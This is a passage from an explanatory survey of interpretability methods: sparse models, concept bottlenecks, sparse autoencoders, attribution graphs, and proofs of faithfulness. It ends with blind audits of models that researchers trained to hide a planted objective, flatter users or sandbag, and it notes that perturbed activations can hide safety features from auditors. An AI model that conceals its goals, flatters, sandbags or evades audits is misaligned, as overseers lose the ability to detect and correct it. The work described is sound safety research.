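Rudin called it a myth that readable models have to be less accurate. One of her main examples is predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS, a commercial score used in US courts, may draw on more than 130 facts about a person, and its formula is secret. A computer search found three rules, based on age, sex and number of earlier offences, that were about as accurate. More generally, Rudin argued that if the data allow many different models with nearly the same accuracy, at least one of them is likely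 to be simple.

The usual reply to Rudin is that her evidence comes mainly from tables, in which every column already means something to a person. She limited her strongest claim to data of that kind. A single pixel or token means very little, so a model of images or text has to build its own concepts. Rudin did describe an image classifier that recognises bird species by comparing parts of a picture with stored examples, and it performs about as well as ordinary networks, but this task is much narrower than writing. Researchers therefore still have to measure how much performance a language model loses when it is trained to be readable.

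### Cutting most of the connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers to complete Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). A zero weight is the same as no connection. In an ordinary transformer, each neuron is connected to thousands of others and can take part in many unrelated computations. Having only a few connections per neuron makes it harder for the network to spread one concept over many neurons.

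Training starts with all the weights in use. After each step, the software keeps the largest weights in every table and sets the others to zero. It keeps fewer and fewer over the first half of training, until about one weight in a thousand is left in the sparsest models. A zeroed weight can return if later steps make it large enough. The software also limits activations, so that in most places in the network only one in four is nonzero.

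The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. To find the circuit for a task, they attached a switch to every neuron and channel. (A channel is one entry in the list of numbers that a transformer passes from layer to layer, or in the smaller lists that an attention head uses.) Turning a switch off froze that part at its average value over the training text. A program learned which switches to turn off by balancing errors on the task against the number of parts still on, to find the smallest circuit that still gave the right continuation a probability of about 86%.

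The researchers tested whether each circuit was sufficient and necessary for its task. A circuit is sufficient if it still does the task when everything outside it is frozen, and necessary if freezing the circuit alone ruins the model's performance. The circuits passed both tests.

### How one model closes a quotation mark

Python accepts text in single or double quotation marks, but the closing mark must match the opening one. In one of the sparse models, the circuit that chooses the closing mark works as follows.

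1. Two neurons in the first layer respond to the opening mark. One is positive for both kinds of mark, so it detects that there is a quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to decide where to look. It therefore gives most of its weight to the opening mark and mostly ignores the words after it.
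3. The head copies the second neuron's signal from there to the end of the text. A positive value makes the model predict a double mark, and a negative value a single one.

The complete circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections, few enough to draw on a whiteboard. The researchers interpreted three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

Even this explanation is slightly idealised, because it treats the signal that triggers the head's search as a constant. When the researchers replaced that signal with a constant over all the training text, the model's performance fell a little under a fifth as much as when they removed the signal. The two neurons and two attention channels also have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which this circuit uses nine. The other 32 may matter for text unrelated to closing quotation marks.

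### What legibility cost

On average, the sparse models' circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predict code equally well. But the sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. If that ratio held at larger sizes, training a sparse equivalent of GPT-3 would take as much computing as training hundreds of GPT-3s.

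Better software could reduce the inefficiency, but much of it comes from the hardware. AI chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights break up the blocks. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second when it works on blocks and about 60 trillion when it doesn't. Gao and colleagues conclude that such models can never be as efficient as ordinary ones, and that training a frontier model this way will be infeasible.

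The researchers also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, which is thousands of times fewer than GPT-3 has. Making a model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both its ability and its legibility, but the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes keeping larger models readable as a challenge.

In a forum post, also titled *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, lead author Leo Gao says the main goal is to build one fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at GPT-3's level, from which researchers could learn how such systems work in general. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, he calls having to train new models a "downside" that the team accepts because the circuits are so clean. He doesn't present the method as a way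 to build products, whereas Rudin proposed deploying the interpretable model itself.

The team also trained a sparse model together with "bridges" to an ordinary four-layer model. The bridges translate activations from one model to the other and back at each step. The team then gave the ordinary model text with a double quotation mark, changed the sparse model's channel for the type of mark, and translated that change into the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to close with a single mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both channels were hand-picked and the model was tiny, but the results suggest that researchers can learn something about an ordinary model by studying a sparse one. Other researchers fit readable networks directly to the layers of ordinary models.

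### A failure found by reading

Another circuit closes a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. One channel marks every opening bracket. An attention head averages that channel over all the text so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list.

An average is an unreliable way to count brackets because it also depends on the number of tokens. Suppose the model closes two brackets when the average is above 0.15 and one when it is below. A simple list with one opening bracket in ten tokens has an average of 0.1, and a nested list with two has an average of 0.2, so the model gets both right. But if the nested list runs to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05 and the model closes only one bracket. A stray opening bracket in an earlier comment can cause the opposite error by raising the average for a simple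 list, so that the model closes two.

Gao and colleagues predicted both failures from the circuit and then produced them. The complete model also failed on long lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. These results are the paper's best evidence that a readable circuit can help assess reliability beyond the examples used to find it. Someone who tested only short lists would have seen no errors, but the circuit shows what kind of input to try next.

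This explanation does not rule out other failures. Its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts that the researchers left out for simplicity add another 1,217. The researchers think this circuit would be hard to trace without examples of the task. Like the apartment formula, the circuit does not give a failure rate.

### Circuits that differ from the model

A circuit can also do the task differently from the model it came from. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeats the work on small models trained on children's stories. It confirms that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but finds that the pruning program can produce circuits that misrepresent the model.

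In one experiment, Drori used pruning to look for a circuit that completes sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him" or "her", to match the first person named. The two names in his pruning examples always had opposite genders, so a circuit could follow either of two rules, matching the first name or choosing the opposite of the second. The full model was still right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it could not have been relying on the second rule. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 produced a circuit that did well enough on the examples, but many of those circuits used the second rule and failed almost completely on names of the same gender.

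He also invented a nonsense task in which the sentence must continue with "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. The program found a circuit of about 30 parts that was right more than 95% of the time, compared with about ten parts for the sensible version, which uses "she" and "he". Choosing which parts to switch off is a form of training, and it can build a mechanism that the full model never uses.

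Drori attributes the problem to the pruning rather than to sparse training. His results may also overstate the problem for OpenAI's circuits, because he set switched-off parts to zero instead of to their average value. He suspects that using averages would have given more faithful circuits, although circuits found that way needed about 100 parts for a task as simple as choosing "he" or "she". The bracket circuit has better support than most because it correctly predicted new failures in the complete model.

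A commenter on Drori's post suggested a stricter test, in which an adversary switches off the most damaging combination of parts outside the circuit. This is close to the pessimal ablation that Gross and colleagues used in their proofs. If the circuit still works, that result is less likely to depend on a convenient choice of what to remove.

### How much of a sparse model can people read?

The circuits cover tasks that researchers chose in advance. To see how readable the rest of such a model is, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) examines individual weights, including a sample from the neuron layers of a sparse OpenAI model.

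The researchers deleted one weight at a time and recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed. A separate language model then wrote short rules to describe those places, such as "the current word is a number from a certain list". The researchers tested the best rule on new text. The rule passed if keeping the weight only where the rule applied restored at least three-quarters of the performance lost by deleting it, and keeping the weight only where the rule did not apply restored at most one-quarter.

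About 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's model passed reliably. In Drori's story models, 9.6% passed in a sparse model and 1.5% in an ordinary one. In Pythia-70m, another ordinary language model, 0.4% passed. Sparse training clearly helps, but this method found no short description that reliably holds up on new text for about 85% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's model. Even a rule that passes describes only when a weight matters, not what it does in those cases.

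OpenAI acknowledges in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) that large parts of its sparse models remain uninterpreted. The behaviour that worries people most is also far more complicated than closing a quotation mark, which takes two neurons and two attention channels. In a reply to Gao's post, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method could scale to the circuits for a model's "high-level goals and principles", which are presumably larger. Gao and colleagues accept that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

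### Naming the concepts in advance

A less demanding way to make a model readable is to constrain only one of its layers. In a concept bottleneck model, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, the network first estimates values for a list of concepts that people have named, then calculates its answer from those estimates alone. For an X-ray of a knee, the concepts might include bone spurs and the width of the gap between the bones, and the answer might be a grade of arthritis. A doctor who disagrees about the bone spurs can change that estimate and see how the grade changes.

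The weakness of this design is leakage, in which a concept unit carries information beyond what its label describes. A unit labelled "bone spurs" usually outputs a number such as 0.90 rather than a yes or no. If the network learns to output 0.90 for older patients with bone spurs and 0.93 for younger ones, the next layer can infer the patient's age from the difference, even though the unit still correctly indicates bone spurs.

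Policymakers who want to be sure that a model does not use race cannot rely on its list of concepts, because race could be missing from the list and still affect the answer through a concept whose name seems unrelated to it. Developers can reduce this leakage by training the concept units separately from the rest of the model, or by rounding their outputs to yes or no, but the model may then also lose useful information.

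### Steerling-8B

In February 2026 the company Guide Labs applied this idea to a language model with 8 billion parameters, which it presented in *Steerling-8B* (2026) as the first inherently interpretable language model. Just before the model chooses its words, a special layer rebuilds its internal list of numbers as a sum:

labelled concepts + unlabelled concepts + remainder.

The model's last step is linear, so the score of every possible next word splits exactly into a share for each concept and a share for the remainder. In an example from the company's technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, someone asks whether to put all their savings into one stock, and the concepts "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets" contribute most to part of the answer. An automated process extracted and named the more than 33,000 labelled concepts. In a small study,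 people rated its names slightly above names written by other people.

Steerling-8B gives up far less efficiency than the sparse models do. Its concept layer takes up about 4% of the parameters, and Guide Labs reports average benchmark scores within roughly 10% of those of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing. That supports Rudin's view that a model can be legible without losing much accuracy. But Steerling-8B is legible in a much weaker sense than her three rules are, because an ordinary transformer with billions of weights still determines how active each concept is. Guide Labs says it does not claim that people can understand the whole model.

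About 88% of the size of the word scores passes through the concept layer. This figure includes the unlabelled concepts, which greatly outnumber the labelled ones, so it does not show how much of the output people can read. An AI judge rated how well each concept's label matched the words it promotes, and the average was 3.77 on a five-point scale.

A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raises the concern that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable even if those concepts have no real effect on its decisions. This concern seems misplaced for the final step, because the concepts' shares add up to the score by construction. Leakage is the more serious possibility, and Guide Labs tries to prevent it by sometimes replacing the model's own concept estimates with the correct labels during training. But none of the report's four measures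 of interpretability directly tests for hidden information in a labelled concept. The figures also come from the company itself, and outsiders seem to have given opinions but not yet run tests of their own.

The announcement also says the model can trace any word it produces to its training data. The technical report describes this tracing as finding training passages that resemble the output, which does not establish that those passages caused it.

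Users can also turn a concept down to steer the model away from a subject. Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot that never recommends a dose of a drug. It could suppress the closest labelled concept, which would make the words that concept promotes less likely. But unlabelled concepts and the remainder can still raise the scores of the same words, so the hospital would have to test the outputs to learn how often the chatbot still recommends a dose.

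## Readable stand-ins for the layers of a language model

Researchers can leave an ordinary model unchanged and train a second, more readable network to imitate part of it, instead of training a new model to be readable. They study this replacement in place of the original. What they learn applies to the original only if the imitation is faithful, meaning that the two compute nearly the same thing.

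### Autoencoders and transcoders

The most common replacement network is the sparse autoencoder. At a given layer, it takes the transformer's list of numbers for one position in the text, h, turns it into a much longer list, f, and then tries to rebuild h from f:

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

rebuilt h = W₂f + b₂

W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, and b₁ and b₂ are lists of numbers that training also sets. Each entry of f is a feature. Its row in W₁ determines when it is active, and its column in W₂ is the direction it contributes to the rebuilt list. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise

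(squared error in the rebuilt h) + λ × (sum of the entries of f).

The first term pushes the autoencoder to keep the information in h, and the second pushes it to use few features at a time. λ sets the balance between the two. Some newer versions, called TopK, drop the second term and keep only the k most active features.

The earlier example of superposition, with three features as arrows on a plane, shows how this can work. The arrows are (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2), and they serve as both the rows of W₁ and the columns of W₂, with b₁ and b₂ set to zero. If only the first feature is present, at strength 2, the two neurons hold (2, 0). Multiplying by W₁ gives 2, −1 and −1, ReLU turns these into 2, 0 and 0, and the autoencoder rebuilds (2, 0) exactly. If the first two features are both present at strength 2, the neurons hold (1, √3). The autoencoder still picks out the right two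 features, but at strength 1, so each number in the rebuilt list is half what it should be.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the training data, no method optimized only to reconstruct the activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

A transcoder has the same structure but a different target. It takes the list that goes into a block of ordinary neurons (an MLP) and tries to predict what comes out:

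W₂ × ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂ ≈ MLP(h)

A transcoder imitates a step of the computation, whereas an autoencoder describes the state between steps. According to *Sparse Transformer* (2026), some researchers conjecture that this makes transcoder features closer to the model's real mechanisms. But nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare them with, so it is hard to tell a true feature from an artefact of the method.

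### How features get their names

Training produces features without names. To name one, researchers collect the passages of text that activate it most and look for what they have in common. Since there can be millions of features, researchers usually use another language model to write the descriptions.

People also make mistakes when they label features. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, studied features that are active when a model adds two numbers. Because there are only 10,000 pairs of whole numbers below 100, they could plot each feature's activity on all of them. They had labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5" after reading examples, but the plot showed that it responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, not to other sums that end in 5, such as 2 + 3. Their paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), asks how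 much worse these errors must be for features related to refusing requests, where nobody can plot every case.

### Tracing one answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Ameisen and colleagues wanted to see how features combine to produce an answer. They trained a transcoder with 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. It is a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer but can add to the predicted output of that layer's neurons and of every later layer's. The prediction for layer 3, for example, is

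W(1→3)f₁ + W(2→3)f₂ + W(3→3)f₃,

where f₁ is the list of features that read from layer 1, and so on. This shortens the explanations. In an 18-layer research model, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for separate transcoders at each layer. The risk is that the original model really does take the longer route.

For a single prompt, the researchers then draw an attribution graph, which shows how active features influence one another and the next word. They first hold the attention weights, and a step that rescales the activations, at the values these had on that prompt. With those fixed, each feature's influence on a later one is simply

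activation of the earlier feature × weight between them,

and adding up all the influences on a feature gives its input. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, and that a "say a capital" feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 1. The two contribute 2 and 3 to "say Austin", for a total of 5.

The transcoder's predictions are never exact, so the graph also has error nodes, which contain whatever the transcoder got wrong on this prompt. Including these errors guarantees that the replacement gives exactly the same output as Haiku, so the match doesn't show that the graph describes Haiku's mechanism correctly.

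A full graph can have millions of connections. A program removes the less influential parts. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. Researchers then group related features by hand.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the resulting graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "say a capital" features to promote "Austin". The graph also shows a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

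The researchers tested this on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the intermediate step is real, even though the model's one-word answer doesn't reveal it.

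Interventions do not always give the result that a graph implies. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph shows one path that estimates the size of the answer and another that works out its last digit. Suppressing the features for the 6 in 36 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the last digit had come from 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 in 59 should give 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The researchers also usually tried an intervention on several ranges of layers and used the range with the largest effect, which makes it easier to confirm a graph.

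### What the graphs left out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and the researchers say that even these examples explain only a small fraction of what the model does.

In Haiku, the transcoder had an average normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, where zero would mean a perfect copy, and used about 235 features per token. For the 18-layer model, the error was about 11.5%, with 88 features per token. When the researchers ran that model's transcoder without the error nodes, its most likely next token matched the original's on half of the test prompts. They had excluded easy prompts, keeping only those that the original got right with less than 80% confidence.

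Ameisen and colleagues also made the same changes to features in the original model and in the corrected replacement, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means identical directions). But the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, so a long chain of steps in a graph deserves less confidence than a short one.

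Some gaps arise because the method holds the attention weights fixed, so it cannot explain why the model attends to some tokens rather than others. In one test, Haiku was asked which year World War II ended and correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph showed that the model copied the letter from the option it had marked as correct, but not how it determined that 1945 was correct.

In another case, someone asked Haiku for a program to search for passwords and scrambled the spelling to disguise the request. Haiku refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal. This is a serious weakness for assessing reliability, because both the model and a transcoder trained on ordinary text are most likely to go wrong on strange inputs.

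Features can also be too specific. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, so a feature that looks like the single "say during" feature on one prompt is one of many narrower features.

A skilled researcher can usually get the overall picture from a successful graph in one or two hours, but testing that picture can take longer, and someone must first train the transcoder. Anthropic has released its tracing tools. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features and their labels, describes replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind.

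The researchers write that they may get lucky and catch a problem when they use these tools in a safety audit, but that there is a very significant chance of missing the computation that matters. They would count a search that finds nothing as only modest evidence that a model is safe.

### Features that change when the words change

If a sentence keeps its meaning when someone rewords it, one might expect the most active features to stay roughly the same. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on five small open models. Tobias Ladner also helps to run the verification competition VNN-COMP. He and Althoff took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, chose a word with several meanings in each, and changed the text before it at three levels:

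- replacing a single word with a synonym
- replacing all the words that carry content
- having a language model rephrase the sentence

They then compared the 20 most active features at the chosen word before and after. The overlap is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one list. Two lists of 20 that share 10 features have an overlap of 10/30, or 0.33. The table gives the average over all layers.

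| Model | Replacement network | One word | All content words | Whole sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
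| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

With one word replaced, an overlap of 0.37 means that the lists share about 11 of their 20 features, and 0.79 means about 18. In the worst layer of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the autoencoder's overlap fell to 0.27 when one word was replaced and to 0.05, or about two shared features, when the whole sentence was rephrased.

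These figures are worse than ordinary paraphrases would produce. Ladner and Althoff recorded the activations for each rewording, drew a box around them, and had a program search the box for the point where the features changed most. The box also contains points that no sentence produces, as with the sentence classifiers in VNN-COMP.

This affects their most striking example, which starts from the sentence "Describe how someone could culture a sample using laboratory equipment available online." At the word "culture", four of the eight strongest features in Gemma 2 2B have biological labels, such as mould growth and molecular biology, which might lead a safety auditor to block the request. All four drop out of the top eight after an attack based on changing "someone" to "somebody". But the program found the activations that suppress them by searching the box, and the published comparison uses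 those activations, not the ones produced by the sentence containing "somebody". The example shows that small changes to the model's activations can hide the warning, though perhaps no simple synonym would.

### Proving how far a stand-in can be from its model

Stable features are not enough. A replacement network that always reported the same harmless features would have a perfect overlap while revealing nothing about the model. Ladner and Althoff therefore also measure how closely the replacement matches the original. They call the two δ-equivalent on a set of activations if, for every h in the set, no entry of

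h − SAE(h), or MLP(h) − TC(h) for a transcoder,

is larger than δ in size. SAE(h) is the list that the autoencoder rebuilds, and TC(h) is the transcoder's prediction. They call the replacement faithful if δ is "sufficiently small", but they do not set a threshold.

They find δ by joining the original and the replacement into a single network that outputs the difference between them. A search for bad inputs gives a lower bound on the largest difference, and a verifier proves an upper bound. They also used a separate program, Lean, to check the mathematical steps they added to the verifier. Each sentence took about 1.4 minutes per layer on a laptop with a graphics processor, so the computation is modest for models of this size.

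For GPT-2's autoencoder at layer 1, the proved limit was typically below 1, about as much as rewording can change the model's own activations. Both the proved limit and the worst difference found by searching rose in later layers, so the rise cannot come only from the verifier overestimating the difference. The transcoder's gap was generally larger than the autoencoder's, because it has to imitate a computation instead of copying its input. Ladner and Althoff think that the stand-ins for later layers may be too unfaithful for meaningful interpretation. That judgment depends partly on scale, because activations tend to grow from layer to layer and δ does not adjust for this.

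The proved limit also depends heavily on the size of the box. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the autoencoder's median limit was 11 when every entry of h could vary by up to 0.01. It rose to 320 at 0.1 and to 51,200 at 0.5, which is too large to be useful.

The method also works on a larger autoencoder with 131,072 features, for Llama 3.2 1B. At layer 1, when one word was replaced, the median difference found by searching was 0.055 and the median proved limit was 0.225. When whole sentences were rephrased, the medians were 0.187 and 1.935. The wider range for rephrased sentences comes largely from the TopK rule, because the verifier has to allow for almost any feature being among those kept.

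### Retraining the autoencoder

Ladner and Althoff then retrained GPT-2's layer-6 autoencoder to make it easier to verify. Ordinary training penalises errors on individual activations, and their version also penalises the size of the whole set of errors that the verifier computes for a box. This cut the median proved limit by about 90%, to around 50. The average number of active features fell from 74 to 14, which makes the autoencoder easier to read. However, it rebuilt the original sentences' activations slightly less accurately.

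The proofs still guarantee very little about which features an auditor would see. Only two or three of the top 20 features are certain to stay there for every point in the box. A feature counts as certain only if fewer than 20 others could overtake it. Only 14 features are active on average, so the top 20 must often include inactive ones, which may make this a poor measure of the retrained network. The true number that stay in the top 20 could also be higher than the proof can show.

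Ladner and Althoff suggest that the remaining instability comes from GPT-2 itself. The model's next-token prediction changes for 21% of the minor rewordings, and a faithful replacement should change along with it. If they are right, an auditor can take the shifting features as a sign that the model itself is unreliable. But the evidence is indirect, because they did not check whether the features change mainly on the sentences where the prediction changes.

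They also warn that a faithful replacement can be incomplete. If it has too few features, it may lack one that represents something unsafe, and an auditor would never see it.

Each of these proofs covers a single layer, and only for activations inside a box drawn around those the researchers sampled. To cover the whole model, they would have to prove that everything each block can output falls inside the next block's box. In GPT-2, which has only 124 million parameters, the box at layer 6 is about five times too small for this. Larger boxes would contain the outputs but, as the layer-6 limits show, they also make the bounds much weaker. Ladner and Althoff hope to close the gap by using more computing power and retraining the model, but they cannot yet prove faithfulness for a complete language model.

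### Labels that fit a random network

A replacement network can also be accurate and easy to label without revealing anything the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. These copies cannot predict text.

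A language model labelled 100 features from each autoencoder. To score a label, the researchers marked words in new passages and asked the language model whether the feature would be active on those words. In many cases the labels for the random networks scored about as well as those for the trained ones. As a check, they also fed a trained model fresh random numbers in place of each word, and the scores fell to near chance.

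A random network turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds to "Tuesday", and "Tuesday" is then an accurate label. Heap and colleagues found that features in the random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens in every layer, whereas the later layers of trained models had features that responded to a wider range, a difference the scores did not reflect.

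Other results are more favourable to autoencoders. Bricken and colleagues (2023) found that label scores did distinguish trained single-layer transformers from random ones, and Heap and colleagues also saw a clearer difference in their smallest models. Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues recommend comparing every result with a random network and treating good scores as useful but insufficient evidence.

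Interventions provide some of the evidence that label scores lack. Replacing Haiku's "Texas" features with "California" features changed its answer to Sacramento, the correct capital. A random network could not produce this result because it contains no information about capitals.

### Different features from the same model

If autoencoders discovered a model's own list of features, training one twice should give roughly the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They used an algorithm to find the best matching between the two sets of features, and counted two matched features as shared only if both their rows in W₁ and their columns in W₂ pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of at least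 0.7).

The two autoencoders shared 42% of their features when trained on a layer of Pythia-160M, and 30% when trained on Llama 3 8B with 131,000 features each. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these unshared features had clear meanings and accurate labels, such as abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, so a single training run can miss features that people would recognise as real.

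So an auditor who finds no "deception" feature in one autoencoder has learned little about whether the model represents deception. Paulo and Belrose conclude that features are useful in practice for dividing up a model's activations, but are not a complete list of what the model uses.

The amount of disagreement depends on the method. Autoencoders that use ReLU and a penalty on activity were more consistent than TopK ones, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU autoencoders on GPT-2 had found that they shared more than 90% of their features. Larger autoencoders agreed less, so scale may not solve the problem, but training for longer increased agreement.

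Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the amount of training data strongly affects which features an autoencoder learns. They compared autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2% of features closely matched with 5 million tokens, and 29% did with 50 million. Yet even the smallest amount of data was enough to rebuild activations almost as well as the full amount, so accurate rebuilding doesn't show that the features are reproducible. More data alone may not bring full agreement, since Paulo and Belrose's Pythia autoencoders were trained on 8 billion tokens and still disagreed. Ghosh and colleagues proved that the features will converge with enough data if, among other conditions, the best possible autoencoder has only one set of features. Nobody has shown that this condition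 holds for real language models.

Defenders of autoencoders reply that the disagreement is less serious than it looks. Lan and colleagues, as summarised by Ghosh and colleagues, found that the features of different autoencoders cover similar spaces overall, even across different language models. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features contribute little to rebuilding activations or to predictions, and that they fall into small groups which together cover the same space each time. Two surveyors might likewise describe the same field with different grid lines. These findings counter the claim that the features are noise, but they are less reassuring for audits. A feature that contributes little on average could still matter on the rare input where a model fails, and an auditor has to read individual features, which change from one autoencoder to another.

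Another defence of sparse autoencoders is to limit what they are used for. A 2025 paper by Peng, Movva and colleagues, cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), recommends in its title using them to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known ones. For discovery, it matters less that another training run would have produced different features, as long as researchers can use the original model to confirm any hypotheses they form from the features.

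## Blind audits of models with planted faults

If features are good for discovering things, they should help people find out what is wrong with a model. Researchers test this with an auditing game. One group, the red team, trains a model to have a particular fault, and another, the blue team, has to find it without being told what it is. Because the red team knows the fault, it can tell whether the audit succeeded. With an ordinary model, nobody has a complete list of faults to check the audit against.

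### The hidden-objective audit

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic reported an auditing game built around a language model that aims for high scores from its reward model. A reward model is a program that scores a language model's answers during training, as a stand-in for human judgement, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the reward model gives higher scores for some odd feature, a language model that aims for high scores will include that feature even when it makes the answer worse for the user. The red team also trained the model to hide this objective.

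*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four blue teams found the planted objective. The teams could use several techniques, including sparse autoencoders. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) attributes their success to inspecting active features.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore repeated the game with an AI agent as the auditor (*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, 2025). The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, and it won 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its early ideas, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

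Pooling helped less than it would have if the runs were independent and a right answer were easy to recognise. Under those conditions, just four agents would succeed 1 − 0.87^4, or about 43%, of the time. Perhaps the agents often made the same mistakes, or some correct findings got lost when the researchers combined them.

In one example, the interpretability tools led the agent to suspect that a model recommended bottled water too often, which the agent then confirmed. Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and a program that searches the training data by meaning were key to winning the hidden-objective game. An outside auditor who received only the model's weights could not use the search program, because it requires the training data. The researchers also used this game while developing the agent, so the agent may succeed less often on other models.

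### How much three successes in four can show

Suppose that each team finds the fault with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least three of the four succeed is

4p³(1 − p) + p⁴,

which is 2.5% when p is about 0.19. At the other end, the chance that at least one team fails is 1 − p⁴, which is 2.5% when p is about 0.99. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate therefore runs from roughly 19% to 99%. The result fits a method that usually fails as well as one that almost never does.

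Even that interval overstates the evidence for how well the method finds faults in general, because all four teams examined the same model. If its fault happened to be easy to find, it was easy for all of them. Their results give some evidence of how hard this fault is to find, but as a test on different faults the game has a sample size of one.

The UK AI Security Institute has also run audit games, in which black-box access was not enough to identify the faulty models. However, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that ten models and a single blue team were too few to estimate a detection rate.

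### Fifty-six models and an AI auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare auditing tools on a wider range of faults. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to each have one of 14 faults. Some faults, such as flattering the user, appear in many ordinary answers, while others appear only in certain situations. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but treats everyone else normally.

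The researchers planted each of 14 faults in two ways, by training a model either on documents that describe a model with the fault or on sample conversations that demonstrate it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. These combinations produced 56 models.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. After investigating a model, it listed ten guesses about the fault, and the audit counted as a success if another language model judged any of them correct. The agent audited each model 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of 896 audits per set.

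The agent could always chat with the model. The extra black-box tools obtained text in less usual ways, for example by having the model write the user's side of a conversation or continue a passage outside any conversation. In the automated versions of these tools, a separate language model wrote many varied prompts so the agent didn't have to.

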